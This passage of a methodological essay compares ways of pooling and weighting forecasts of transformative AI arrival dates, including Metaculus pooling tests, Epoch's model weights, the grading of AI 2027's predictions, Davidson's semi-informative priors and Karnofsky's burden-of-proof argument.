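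Sometimes neither average is right. In Mennen's example, two experts begin at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each expert's evidence counts 3:1 against the event, so together it counts 9:1 against, and the right answer is 10%. If they had both begun at 10% and ended at 25%, the right answer would be 50%. In Ord's example, players A, B and C are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. A and B each look at their own card and report a 50% chance that C has the highest. Neither of them can have the king, so C certainly has it, but any average of their forecasts is 50%.

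### Tests on resolved questions

Sevilla has put more weight on forecasting records than on the theory. His main evidence is a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which compared ways of combining about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about geopolitics. The plain logarithmic pool beat both the average probability and the median on the Brier score. Extremising, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, did better still. It helps when forecasters are too cautious. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and neither averaging probabilities nor logarithmic pooling was clearly better. But the participants' probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar answers.

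The larger test used 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, most of them with between 34 and 188 forecasters. A forecaster writing as Simon M compared several rules for combining the forecasts, using equal weights and also the platform's own weights, which favour recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts favoured | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |
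| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |

Mennen wasn't persuaded by results like these. The logarithmic pool usually lies further from 50% than the linear pool, and the forecasters in both studies had been too cautious, so any rule that moved their forecasts away from 50% would have looked good. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident until about 2020 and have been much better calibrated since.

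Sevilla applied a range of extremising powers to both averages and compared the best result for each. The best Brier scores were identical, but the logarithmic pool still had the better logarithmic score, so its remaining advantage came from very high or very low probabilities. He chose the powers after seeing the answers, which weakens the result. Simon M also looked at the 330 most recent questions, from after calibration had improved. The logarithmic pool scored 0.090 and the linear pool 0.094, so the gap had shrunk but hadn't closed.

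A simulation posted under Mennen's essay suggests one reason for the advantage. In it, the probability of an event drifts from 50% towards 0% or 100% as information comes in, and each expert sees its value at a random moment. Experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so averaging log-odds, which gives extreme answers more weight, favours the better-informed experts. Mennen accepted this as a good case for averaging log-odds.

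Timeline models may show the reverse pattern. Semi-informative priors gives a low probability for 2050 partly because it leaves out the details of how AI systems improve, so a more extreme probability among these models isn't a sign of more information.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these tests to arrival dates. Metaculus forecasters see how their questions turn out and improve with practice, but no one has ever been scored on a date for TAI. Dozens of them answer each question, so one unusual forecast rarely matters, whereas Epoch's pool has five models and one of them has half the weight. Metaculus users also tended to overestimate how often events would happen. When the average of the probabilities is below 50%, the logarithmic pool usually gives a lower figure, so part of its success may come from correcting that bias. Nobody knows whether timeline models have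 a similar bias.

The tests also scored single probabilities, so none compared pooling densities with pooling each year's odds, a choice that moved the median by ten years in the example above. Grilo suggested repeating the Metaculus test on only those questions where forecasters disagreed widely, which would resemble the timeline models more closely.

Until someone runs a test of that kind, the linear pool seems the safer choice for models and the logarithmic pool a reasonable one for judgements. The Metaculus scores also suggest that favouring recent forecasts deserves more effort than choosing how to average. Favouring recent forecasts improved the score by 0.014 to 0.016, while switching from averaging probabilities to log-odds improved it by 0.006 to 0.008.

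## Setting weights when no model has a track record

In the test on resolved Metaculus questions, favouring recent forecasts helped more than changing the averaging rule. Metaculus's own prediction, which also takes account of each forecaster's past accuracy, did better still, although it later fell behind. Its Brier score on a somewhat smaller set of questions was 0.110, against 0.116 for the average of log-odds that favoured recent forecasts. A platform can weight people this way because it records when they made their forecasts and how earlier ones turned out. Timeline models have no such record, so anyone pooling them needs another basis for the weights. This could be credence in a model's assumptions, the accuracy of its inputs so far, shorter-term predictions that have come due, or the modeller's own confidence. Someone who trusts none of these can use equal weights.

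### Credence in the assumptions

Epoch AI set the weights using its staff's credence in each model. The average weight for biological anchors was 0.50, but the eight answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. The table shows the pooled results using each person's own weights.

| Staff member | Weight on biological anchors | Weight on semi-informative priors | By 2050, linear | By 2050, logarithmic | By 2100, linear |
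|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 41% | 39% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 38% | 35% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 35% | 32% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 26% | 22% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25% | 20% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 16% | 13% | 33% |

The chance of TAI by 2050 runs from 16% to 41%, depending on whose weights one uses. Switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool changes it by only two to five percentage points for any one person. The median is even more sensitive to the weights, falling around 2060 for the person who most favoured biological anchors and after 2100 for five of the eight. Epoch's printed median of 2089 doesn't show this gap of at least 40 years between colleagues in the same organisation.

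Weights matter this much only when the forecasts disagree. The staff also differed on how to weight the judgement-based forecasts, giving Samotsvety from 0.24 to 0.55, but the pooled chance of transformative AI by 2050 stays between 54% and 59% with any of their weights.

Epoch's warning that the averaging rule matters even more than the weights is therefore wrong for the probability by 2050, as it is for the median. It could be right for late dates, such as the year by which TAI is 90% likely. For the two forecasters described earlier, who give TAI a 5% and a 0.5% chance each year, the linear pool takes 321 years to reach 90%, whereas pooling the odds for each year takes 95. Changing the weights has a smaller effect. The linear pool takes 183 years if the slower forecaster gets a quarter of the weight instead of half, and 402 if it gets three quarters. Epoch published a 90% date for its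 models, the year 3022, but few decisions depend on it. The warning could also be right for someone who averages dates instead of probabilities.

To assign a credence to a model, a person must be able to judge its assumptions separately from its conclusion. The staff's answers suggest that this is difficult. According to Epoch, they differed mainly in how strongly they preferred inside views to outside views, and those who gave biological anchors a high weight tended to give Cotra's personal forecast a high weight too. That correlation is reasonable, since she derived her forecast from the same model. But if one general attitude determines most of the weights, eight people's scores for ten forecasts contain much less information than they seem to.

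Some weights have little effect on the forecast. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors in the biological anchors report roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor based on a human brain planning over hours to days barely changes the result. Critics of the report nonetheless spent much effort on its strangest anchors. Epoch's pool has no such cancellation, because the model with the largest weight also has the highest probability for 2050.

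### Why waiting teaches little

It might seem that time will settle the weights. Each year without TAI counts against the models that expected it early, and Bayes' rule determines by how much:

new weight ∝ old weight × the model's probability of no arrival so far

The new weights then have to add up to 1. The table applies this to Epoch's five models.

| Model | Weight in 2023 | Chance of no TAI by 2030 | Weight if none by 2030 | Chance of no TAI by 2050 | Weight if none by 2050 |
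|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 92% | 0.49 | 53% | 0.37 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 94% | 0.28 | 89% | 0.35 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 97% | 0.17 | 92% | 0.21 |
| Insights | 0.03 | 96% | 0.03 | 92% | 0.04 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 99% | 0.03 | 75% | 0.03 |

Seven years without TAI would lower the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to 0.49. The pooled chance of TAI by 2050 would fall from 29% to 24%, but it would fall almost as far with the old weights, because seven of the years would have passed. Even if TAI had not arrived by 2050, biological anchors would still have the largest weight.

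If TAI hasn't arrived by 2030, that will do little to separate the models, because an observation can separate two models only if they gave it different probabilities, and all five gave TAI before 2030 a low probability. An arrival by 2030 wouldn't separate them much either. It would raise the weight on biological anchors to about 0.63, but by then the forecast would no longer be needed.

A model that gives a high probability to early dates loses more weight if those dates pass without TAI. Suppose a forecaster pools biological anchors, the Direct Approach on its current inputs and semi-informative priors with equal weights. They give TAI by 2030 probabilities of 8%, 57% and 6%. If TAI has not arrived by then, the weight of the Direct Approach falls from 0.33 to 0.19. This test works only if the forecaster commits to one version of the model in advance. Epoch has already moved the Direct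 Approach's median once by revising its inputs, and another revision before 2030 could prevent most of that drop.

### Scoring the inputs

A model's input forecasts can be checked sooner than its arrival date, so they can help set its weight. This works only if the inputs can later be measured, as spending and the price of computing power can. Biological anchors and Davidson's model both have such inputs. On a logarithmic scale, the two models forecast about 54% of the annual growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten reports, mostly because they underestimated algorithmic progress.

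Turning that 54% into a weight is harder, and may be the wrong response. A forecaster who knows the error can put in the measured rate and run the model again, as Crox did with Davidson's. Lowering the model's weight for the old error as well would count the same evidence twice. A penalty makes more sense for a model that nobody has updated. Epoch's staff, for example, penalized the brain emulation model for its failed projections of computing power.

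Scoring models on their inputs also favours those with few inputs that can be checked. The main inputs to semi-informative priors include the date when AI research began and the chance that the first attempt would have succeeded, and no later measurement will show that either was wrong. A forecaster who lowers a model's weight each time one of its inputs proves wrong will therefore give outside views like this one more weight in the combined forecast, even if the compute models' inputs were mostly good.

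A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the biological anchors forecast may have come largely from social pressure and a sense of what sounded reasonable. If so, using a better estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020 would have led to changes in other inputs that kept the date about the same. The commenter didn't claim to know whether this happened. If it did, correcting one input afterwards gives a date that nobody's method produced, and the accuracy of the inputs is poor evidence about the method.

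The best protection against bias is for modellers to choose inputs before seeing the results. The AI Futures Project, the group around Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, said in 2026 that its members had tried to do this but might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also disclosed that Lifland had looked at a simplified model's output before setting some of his inputs.

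### Predictions that have come due

A model or scenario may also predict intermediate steps on the way to TAI. The most thorough grading of such predictions is for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025. It describes AI development month by month and ends with AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first months with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, the group estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. The overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

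The 65% depends on several choices. The group averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figures because it was more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That is a good reason, but it is also a judgement about weights, which the grading was supposed to inform.

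Individual items were no easier to score. METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was very low. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributed this mostly to a revised estimate of the starting point, and much less to the rate of improvement.

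The scenario had also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems. The best score when the scenario came out was 72%. By the group's own grading, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, which is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, called the prediction "remarkably close", but it used a score of 82% from the end of September. It also listed the August model, Claude Opus 4.1, at 80%, while the group's 74.5% is for the same model. A grader can therefore judge a clear miss to be nearly correct by allowing a few months' delay and using a more favourable score.

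By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, or about 75%. Some of that rise may have come from the group dropping the old benchmark predictions from its list, including the one that had been so far off. At 75%, its Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The group defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

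The grading helps correct the dates of one scenario. Weighting rival models requires them all to predict the same quantities, and biological anchors included no forecast of company revenue or coding scores for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, analyses a survey in which people forecast the year's progress. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, expecting 88% against an actual 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Modellers could use their models to answer the same questions, which would give the models something like a record within a year or two. Because the survey's two errors ran in opposite directions, a model's ranking would still depend on whether revenue or test scores better indicate that TAI is approaching.

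### When an intermediate prediction fails badly

Intermediate evidence can be far more informative than the absence of TAI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had estimated progress at three quarters of the scenario's pace.

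The most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. If a rival model had put it at 20%, and the two had started with equal weights, Bayes' rule would now give the rival a weight of at least 83%. The published pools contain no such rival, because hardly any other timeline model forecasts this speed-up.

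Instead, Lifland and colleagues kept their model and looked only at the simulated runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They were forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the matching runs, the median date was February 2027. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's median had been shortly before 2029. But few of the model's runs match the speed-up, so the other inputs in those runs may be unusual too. An observation that was very unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model as well as to change its date. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

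The evidence is also in dispute. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests or *AI 2027* suggest. He finds that the gap is widening, since the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicts. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released comparable detail, whereas METR's estimate is about Anthropic. Both could be right about the companies they studied, in which case a model could earn a high or a low weight depending on which company its grader looked at.

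### The modeller's own confidence

Modellers know their own models' weak points well, and some publish lower probabilities than their models give. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the group's model was too confident when it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to giving a weight of nearly 0.9 to the model and the rest to a forecast with no arrival before 2035.

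Lifland had made a similar adjustment before. The group's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By August 2026 he thought his later date looked more accurate, so he also moved the new model's date later, though by less. In November, METR's estimate moved everyone's forecasts earlier. Allowing for unknown errors is sensible, but a modeller who always adjusts in the same direction is also predicting which way the model is wrong.

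Discounts of this kind depend on modellers judging their own work well, and they are hard to compare between people. A cautious author who admits many weaknesses would lose weight to an overconfident one who admits none. Treating a narrow curve as a sign of confidence, as inverse-variance weighting does, has the same defect.

Weights that one team gives to its own methods are easier to interpret, because the same people judge all of the methods. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways, based on METR's task lengths, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Its members gave the most weight to the programmer speed-up because they were more confident about how large a speed-up an Automated Coder would bring than about the revenue or task length that would go with it. This reason doesn't require a track record. The weights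 made little difference here, since all three methods gave similar dates.

### Equal weights

Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a plain average does better than weights estimated from past errors, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimated weights have errors of their own. Suppose two unbiased models forecast the same date, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ between them. The best weight for the first model is:

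w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If two models have typical errors of 10 and 12 years and those errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the first model is 0.59. If the correlation ρ is 0.8, the best weight is 0.92, and if ρ is 0.9, it is 1.29, which gives the other model a negative weight. The best weight therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody can measure for timeline models. With ρ at 0.8, using the best weights instead of equal weights only reduces the typical error of the average from 10.4 years to 10.0. Using 0.92 when the errors are really uncorrelated gives a typical error of 9.3 years, against 7.8 for equal weights.

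Models in the same family share inputs, so their errors are highly correlated. This makes the ideal weights unstable and leaves little to gain from finding them, which strengthens the case for equal weights within a family but not across families. Suppose there are ten versions of a compute model, each with a typical error of 10 years and a correlation of 0.8 with the others, and one unrelated model with the same typical error. Weighting all eleven equally gives an error of 8.3 years. Giving half the weight to the unrelated model and splitting the other half equally among the ten versions reduces the error to 6.7 years.

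The puzzle also concerns forecasts of roughly similar quality whose errors partly offset one another. When models share a mistake, as Cotra's and Davidson's did on algorithmic progress, every weighting of them is wrong in the same direction. Nobody can show that the five models in Epoch's review are of similar quality, and Epoch's staff plainly didn't think they were, since they gave the insights model a weight of 0.03. But they disagreed widely about the larger weights, which is a reason to move those some way towards equality.

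Anyone using equal weights still has to decide what counts as one model. Weighting all five of Epoch's models equally gives a 20% chance of TAI by 2050 and 44% by 2100. Counting the three outside-view models as one, and weighting it equally with biological anchors and brain emulation, raises those chances to 27% and 62%.

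## Combining base-rate priors with compute models

The outside-view model with the most weight in Epoch's pool is Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors. He meant it to be a starting point that forecasters adjust for evidence about AI. One way to make the adjustment is to average it with a compute model. Some other ways count the growth of computing power twice.

### Seventy failed trials

Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving starts from a thought experiment in which someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year they learn how much time, labour and compute the field has used, and that nobody has built AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. What probability should this person give to AGI in the coming years?

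One starting point is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Applied from 1956, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast. These high early probabilities also inflate the rule's later forecasts, such as a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

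Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability that suits the project:

chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures = 1 / (n + 1/first-trial probability)

His best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which means even odds of success within 299 years. After 70 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/370. To get the chance for the next ten years, we multiply the chances of failing in each:

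369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379, or 97.4%

That leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. The same formula gives 3.2% for the first ten years of research, so seven decades of failure have lowered the forecast only slightly. A much lower forecast requires assuming that AGI looked extremely hard to build before anyone tried.

The first-trial probability therefore matters most, and Davidson admits that his evidence for it is weak. He looked for comparable projects:

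- He listed 11 technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he lowered the implied chance of success to 25% in the first century, or 1/300 for the first year.
- Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a value below 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 a year. This is his best data, but he considers it the least relevant.
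- Scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a first-trial probability above 1/100, we should expect an implausible number of them to succeed within a decade.

He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. This range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/300 gives 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. Putting that number into the formula would give a 15% chance by 2036.

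The other inputs matter less. The formula above assumes that the prior is worth one imagined success. If it is worth half of one, each failure counts double and the 4.2% falls to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, with less weight on years of slow progress, lowers it to about 3%.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless because there is no clear first trial at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson has a good answer to the first objection, since switching from yearly to monthly trials leaves the forecast the same if the first-trial probability is lowered to match. He has no comparable answer to the objection that the probability is a guess, which is why his range is so wide.

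### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more work than one in 1960. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. He estimated that the field was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so the 64 years to 2020 count as 159 years in a typical field and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

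He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. This requires an exchange rate between compute and research, which Davidson derived from the OpenAI study of image classifiers that Cotra also used. Over the study's seven years, the compute requirement halved about 5.5 times, while total research effort roughly doubled. One doubling of research therefore seemed equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

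Compute doubled about 59 times from what one dollar bought in 1956 to what GPT-3's training used in 2020. Davidson expected 11 more doublings by 2036 if the largest training run that year cost $100 million, and 21 if it cost $100 billion. The resulting chances of AGI by 2036 are 7% and 13%, respectively.

Two further versions set the first-trial probability from biology. One gives AGI even odds by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs by age 30, about 10^24 FLOP. The other gives it even odds by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, and starts counting trials at 10^21 FLOP. Running a brain-sized system for two weeks takes roughly 10^21 FLOP, and Davidson assumed a developer would need at least that much for debugging.

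He then gave 30% of the initial weight to calendar years, 30% to research effort, 30% to compute and 10% to AGI being impossible. These weights describe what someone might have believed in 1956, so he updated them by Bayes' rule using the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. The table repeats the calculation from his published inputs, with a $1 billion training run in 2036.

| Version | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
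|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Research effort | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute, exchange rate with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Compute, brain's lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The total is 7.4%. Davidson's own figure is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%.

Updating the weights changes little here, since the initial weights would give 7.6%, but Davidson shows that skipping the update leads to contradictions. Suppose someone thinks a button is equally likely to make a sound half the time or never. They must give three silent presses in a row at least a 50% chance, because the button may never make a sound. But if they never revise their weights, they give each press a 25% chance of a sound, which makes the chance of three silent presses only 42%.

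The 8% estimate also doesn't account for anything known about AI systems in 2021, which were not close to AGI. If we rule out AGI before the end of 2025, Davidson's estimate for 2036 drops to 4.6%. Most of the drop comes from the forecast period being five years shorter.

### Three ways of joining the prior to a compute model

The simplest way to combine a base-rate prior with a compute model is to mix the two distributions, as Epoch did. Davidson gives similar advice, telling readers who find Cotra's report convincing to move towards her probabilities, and to move further the more they trust it.

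A mixture is easy to calculate and always lies between the two forecasts, but it keeps the parts of each that later evidence has ruled out. With equal weights, half of the mixture still comes from a forecast based only on the size of the AI field since 1956 and its lack of success.

A forecaster could instead treat the compute model as evidence and update the prior with Bayes' rule. Going from the prior's 11% chance of TAI by 2050 to the 47% in biological anchors multiplies the odds by about 7, and going from 20% to 78% for 2100 multiplies them by about 14. Anyone who adopts the biological anchors forecast outright implicitly claims that the evidence about compute is this strong. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often a careful compute model would give such high probabilities if TAI were still far off, and nobody has a record to estimate this from.

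Using the compute model's own odds as the strength of the evidence is a mistake. The odds for 47% are 0.89, and multiplying the odds of the 11% prior by 0.89 gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2050, lower than either forecast. A probability just under 50% would be evidence against TAI only for someone who had started at 50%, but for someone who had started at 11% it should count heavily in favour.

Updating a prior on individual facts works better than updating it on a whole model. For example, the lack of AGI by the end of 2025 rules out every arrival date up to then, so nobody has to judge how strongly it counts as evidence.

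The third way is to define trials in compute, so that one model contains both the base rate and the compute trend. Davidson's evolution version already does this. Given that GPT-3 used about 10^23.5 FLOP and wasn't AGI, the chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10^30 FLOP is 6.5/29, or 22%, and by 10^35 it is 34%. These probabilities can then be dated using a forecast of when the largest training run will reach each size. Cotra's median requirement is also about 10^35 FLOP, but she counts better algorithms as extra compute and Davidson's version doesn't, so the two aren't directly comparable.

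This approach uses evidence from failures that the other two can miss. Each time a larger training run fails to produce AGI, the model rules out more of the possible compute requirements. A compute model should update its own distribution in the same way, especially at the low end, where developers have already exceeded some of Cotra's estimates for a human lifetime.

Davidson's formula has a very long tail, which causes a problem if the forecaster also believes that some amount of compute would almost certainly be enough. When set to give a 90% chance of AGI somewhere between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP, it puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. He recommends spreading the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude instead. Doing so for the evolution estimate raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 13–22% to 15–29%, depending on spending.

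For someone who thinks compute is the main driver of progress, a single model with compute trials seems better than a mixture, because failures and growth are both measured in compute. A mixture makes more sense for someone who doubts that premise, since the model with calendar-year trials doesn't depend on it.

### When the compute trend enters twice

Semi-informative priors is an outside view, but Davidson's central estimate already includes a good deal of Cotra's work. The compute versions use her data on past hardware prices and her projections for 2036. Of their 30 points of initial weight, 25 go to versions that rely on brains or evolution. If we drop all the compute versions from the table and rescale the rest, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 7.4% to 4.8%, so more than a third of the supposed base rate comes from the compute trend.

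Suppose a forecaster thinks that the growth of compute triples the odds of AGI by 2036. A prior of 4.8% then becomes 13%. A prior of 7.4% becomes 19%, but that prior already includes the growth of compute, so the forecaster has counted it twice.

Mixing the distributions makes their shared reliance on compute harder to see but doesn't remove it. Epoch gave semi-informative priors a weight of 0.28, and in 2020 about 28% of that model's own weight was on compute. This adds about 0.08 to the 0.50 Epoch gave biological anchors, so compute has about 0.58 of the total weight. An error in Cotra's hardware forecast would affect both parts of the mixture.

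The fix is to leave compute trials out of the prior before combining it with a compute model. The research-effort version of the prior is less of a problem, although investors who pay for more chips usually pay for more researchers too. Davidson warns of a similar error within his own model. Someone who chose 1/300 because they expected AI research to grow unusually fast has already accounted for that growth, and should put more weight on calendar years.

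### The burden of proof

Some people think a prior should lower a compute model's forecast by much more than a few points. They argue that TAI this century would be so extraordinary that rough estimates of training compute can't make it likely. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, took this reaction seriously, partly because he had shared it, and tried to quantify it.

His most sceptical calculation concerns the claim that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky put the probability for this century at 15–30%. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes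 evidence that multiplies the odds by about 176, and no timeline model provides evidence nearly that strong.

Karnofsky replied that this isn't a random century. If civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the first. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for more than about 80 centuries. He thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He admitted that this was still about a hundred times lower than his own figure.

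He then argued that, starting from other outside views, much weaker evidence would support his forecast. Semi-informative priors gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and raising that to his own two thirds multiplies the odds by only 8.

The evidence from economic history is mixed. Growth has been a few per cent a year for two centuries, which is a reason to doubt that AI will soon raise it to 100% a year. Karnofsky said this made him especially sceptical that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. A companion report from Open Philanthropy concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

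Another common objection is that experts have always said human-level AI was imminent. Karnofsky answers with Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts, which found one main period of such optimism, from 1956 to 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks.

A sceptic can fairly reply that these reference classes are also a choice. Davidson's prior is high because a serious scientific field is trying to build AGI, and the sceptic could object that the same method would make any ambitious goal look likely. Davidson answers that for the philosopher's stone he would use a much earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on impossibility. His answer is reasonable, but it shows how much the result depends on judgements outside the formula.

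Karnofsky's best point is that a strong prior can dominate only if we are nearly certain it is right. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a 0.1% prior for TAI this century and to Davidson's 20%. The average is 10%, and evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 raises it to 47%. To stay below 10% after the same evidence, they would need at least 94% credence in the 0.1% prior. The example favours the sceptic, because 1 in 1,000 was the chance of this being the most important century, and TAI could arrive without making it so. A sceptic who accepts Davidson's prior can still dispute the factor of 8, which depends on the quality of the compute models.

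### How Samotsvety changed its method

In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. When Yagudin and colleagues published the group's update in January 2023, the average forecast was 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041, and 81% by 2100. The date by which the group saw a roughly one-in-three chance had moved about twelve years earlier, while the probability for 2100 had risen by only eight points. Yagudin and colleagues described the old figures as "a bit lower", whereas 80,000 Hours calls the new dates considerably earlier. Which description fits better depends on whether one looks at 2100 or the next two decades.

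Some members still relied on base rates, but the group's new year-by-year approach led it to consider factors that base rates and typical compute models leave out, such as the chance of a slowdown or of a war over Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made. Yagudin and colleagues guessed that AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely without a conflict there.

A change of method can move dates this far even without new evidence. Suppose a forecaster's inside view gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2042 and their prior gives 10%. Raising the weight on the inside view from 44% to 82% raises the forecast from 32% to 51%, about where Samotsvety ended up.

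Davidson's account of when a prior is useful partly supports this move. He says there is no point in calculating a base rate for the next iPhone's release if Apple has already announced the date. Evidence about AGI is far weaker than that, but there was more of it in early 2023 than when he wrote. Samotsvety's members had also discussed whether the arguments that reached them were a biased selection.

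Nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the new method, because Yagudin and colleagues also credit extra time to think and new information, and they don't estimate how much each contributed. The eight members' individual 50% dates ranged from 2034 to 2060, and the published table doesn't show which members still relied on the priors.

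## Building one model instead of averaging several

Forecasters can combine rival hypotheses before calculating any dates. If two models differ only in how much effective compute TAI needs, forecasters can build one model with that requirement as an uncertain input, assign a probability to each estimate, and calculate the dates once. Some of the best-known timeline models already do this, so a single published forecast may combine several hypotheses.

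### Biological anchors as a mixture

Cotra's model uses a linear pool of anchors for one input, the compute requirement, and applies the same forecast of spending, hardware and algorithms to every anchor. Suppose three anchors put the requirement at 10^30, 10^35 and 10^40 FLOP, with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, with effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, they give dates of 2033, 2042 and 2051. If the growth rate is instead 10.7-fold a year, changing that one number moves the dates to 2027, 2032 and 2037. Someone who had averaged three finished forecasts would have to correct each one separately.

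In this example, dropping the outer anchors leaves the median at 2042 because they roughly cancel, as Astral Codex Ten noted of Cotra's. But at the slower growth rate, dropping them also cuts the chance of TAI by 2035 from 25% to zero. The effect on Cotra's model would be less extreme because her anchors are broad ranges, but an anchor that hardly affects the median can still matter to someone planning for an early arrival.

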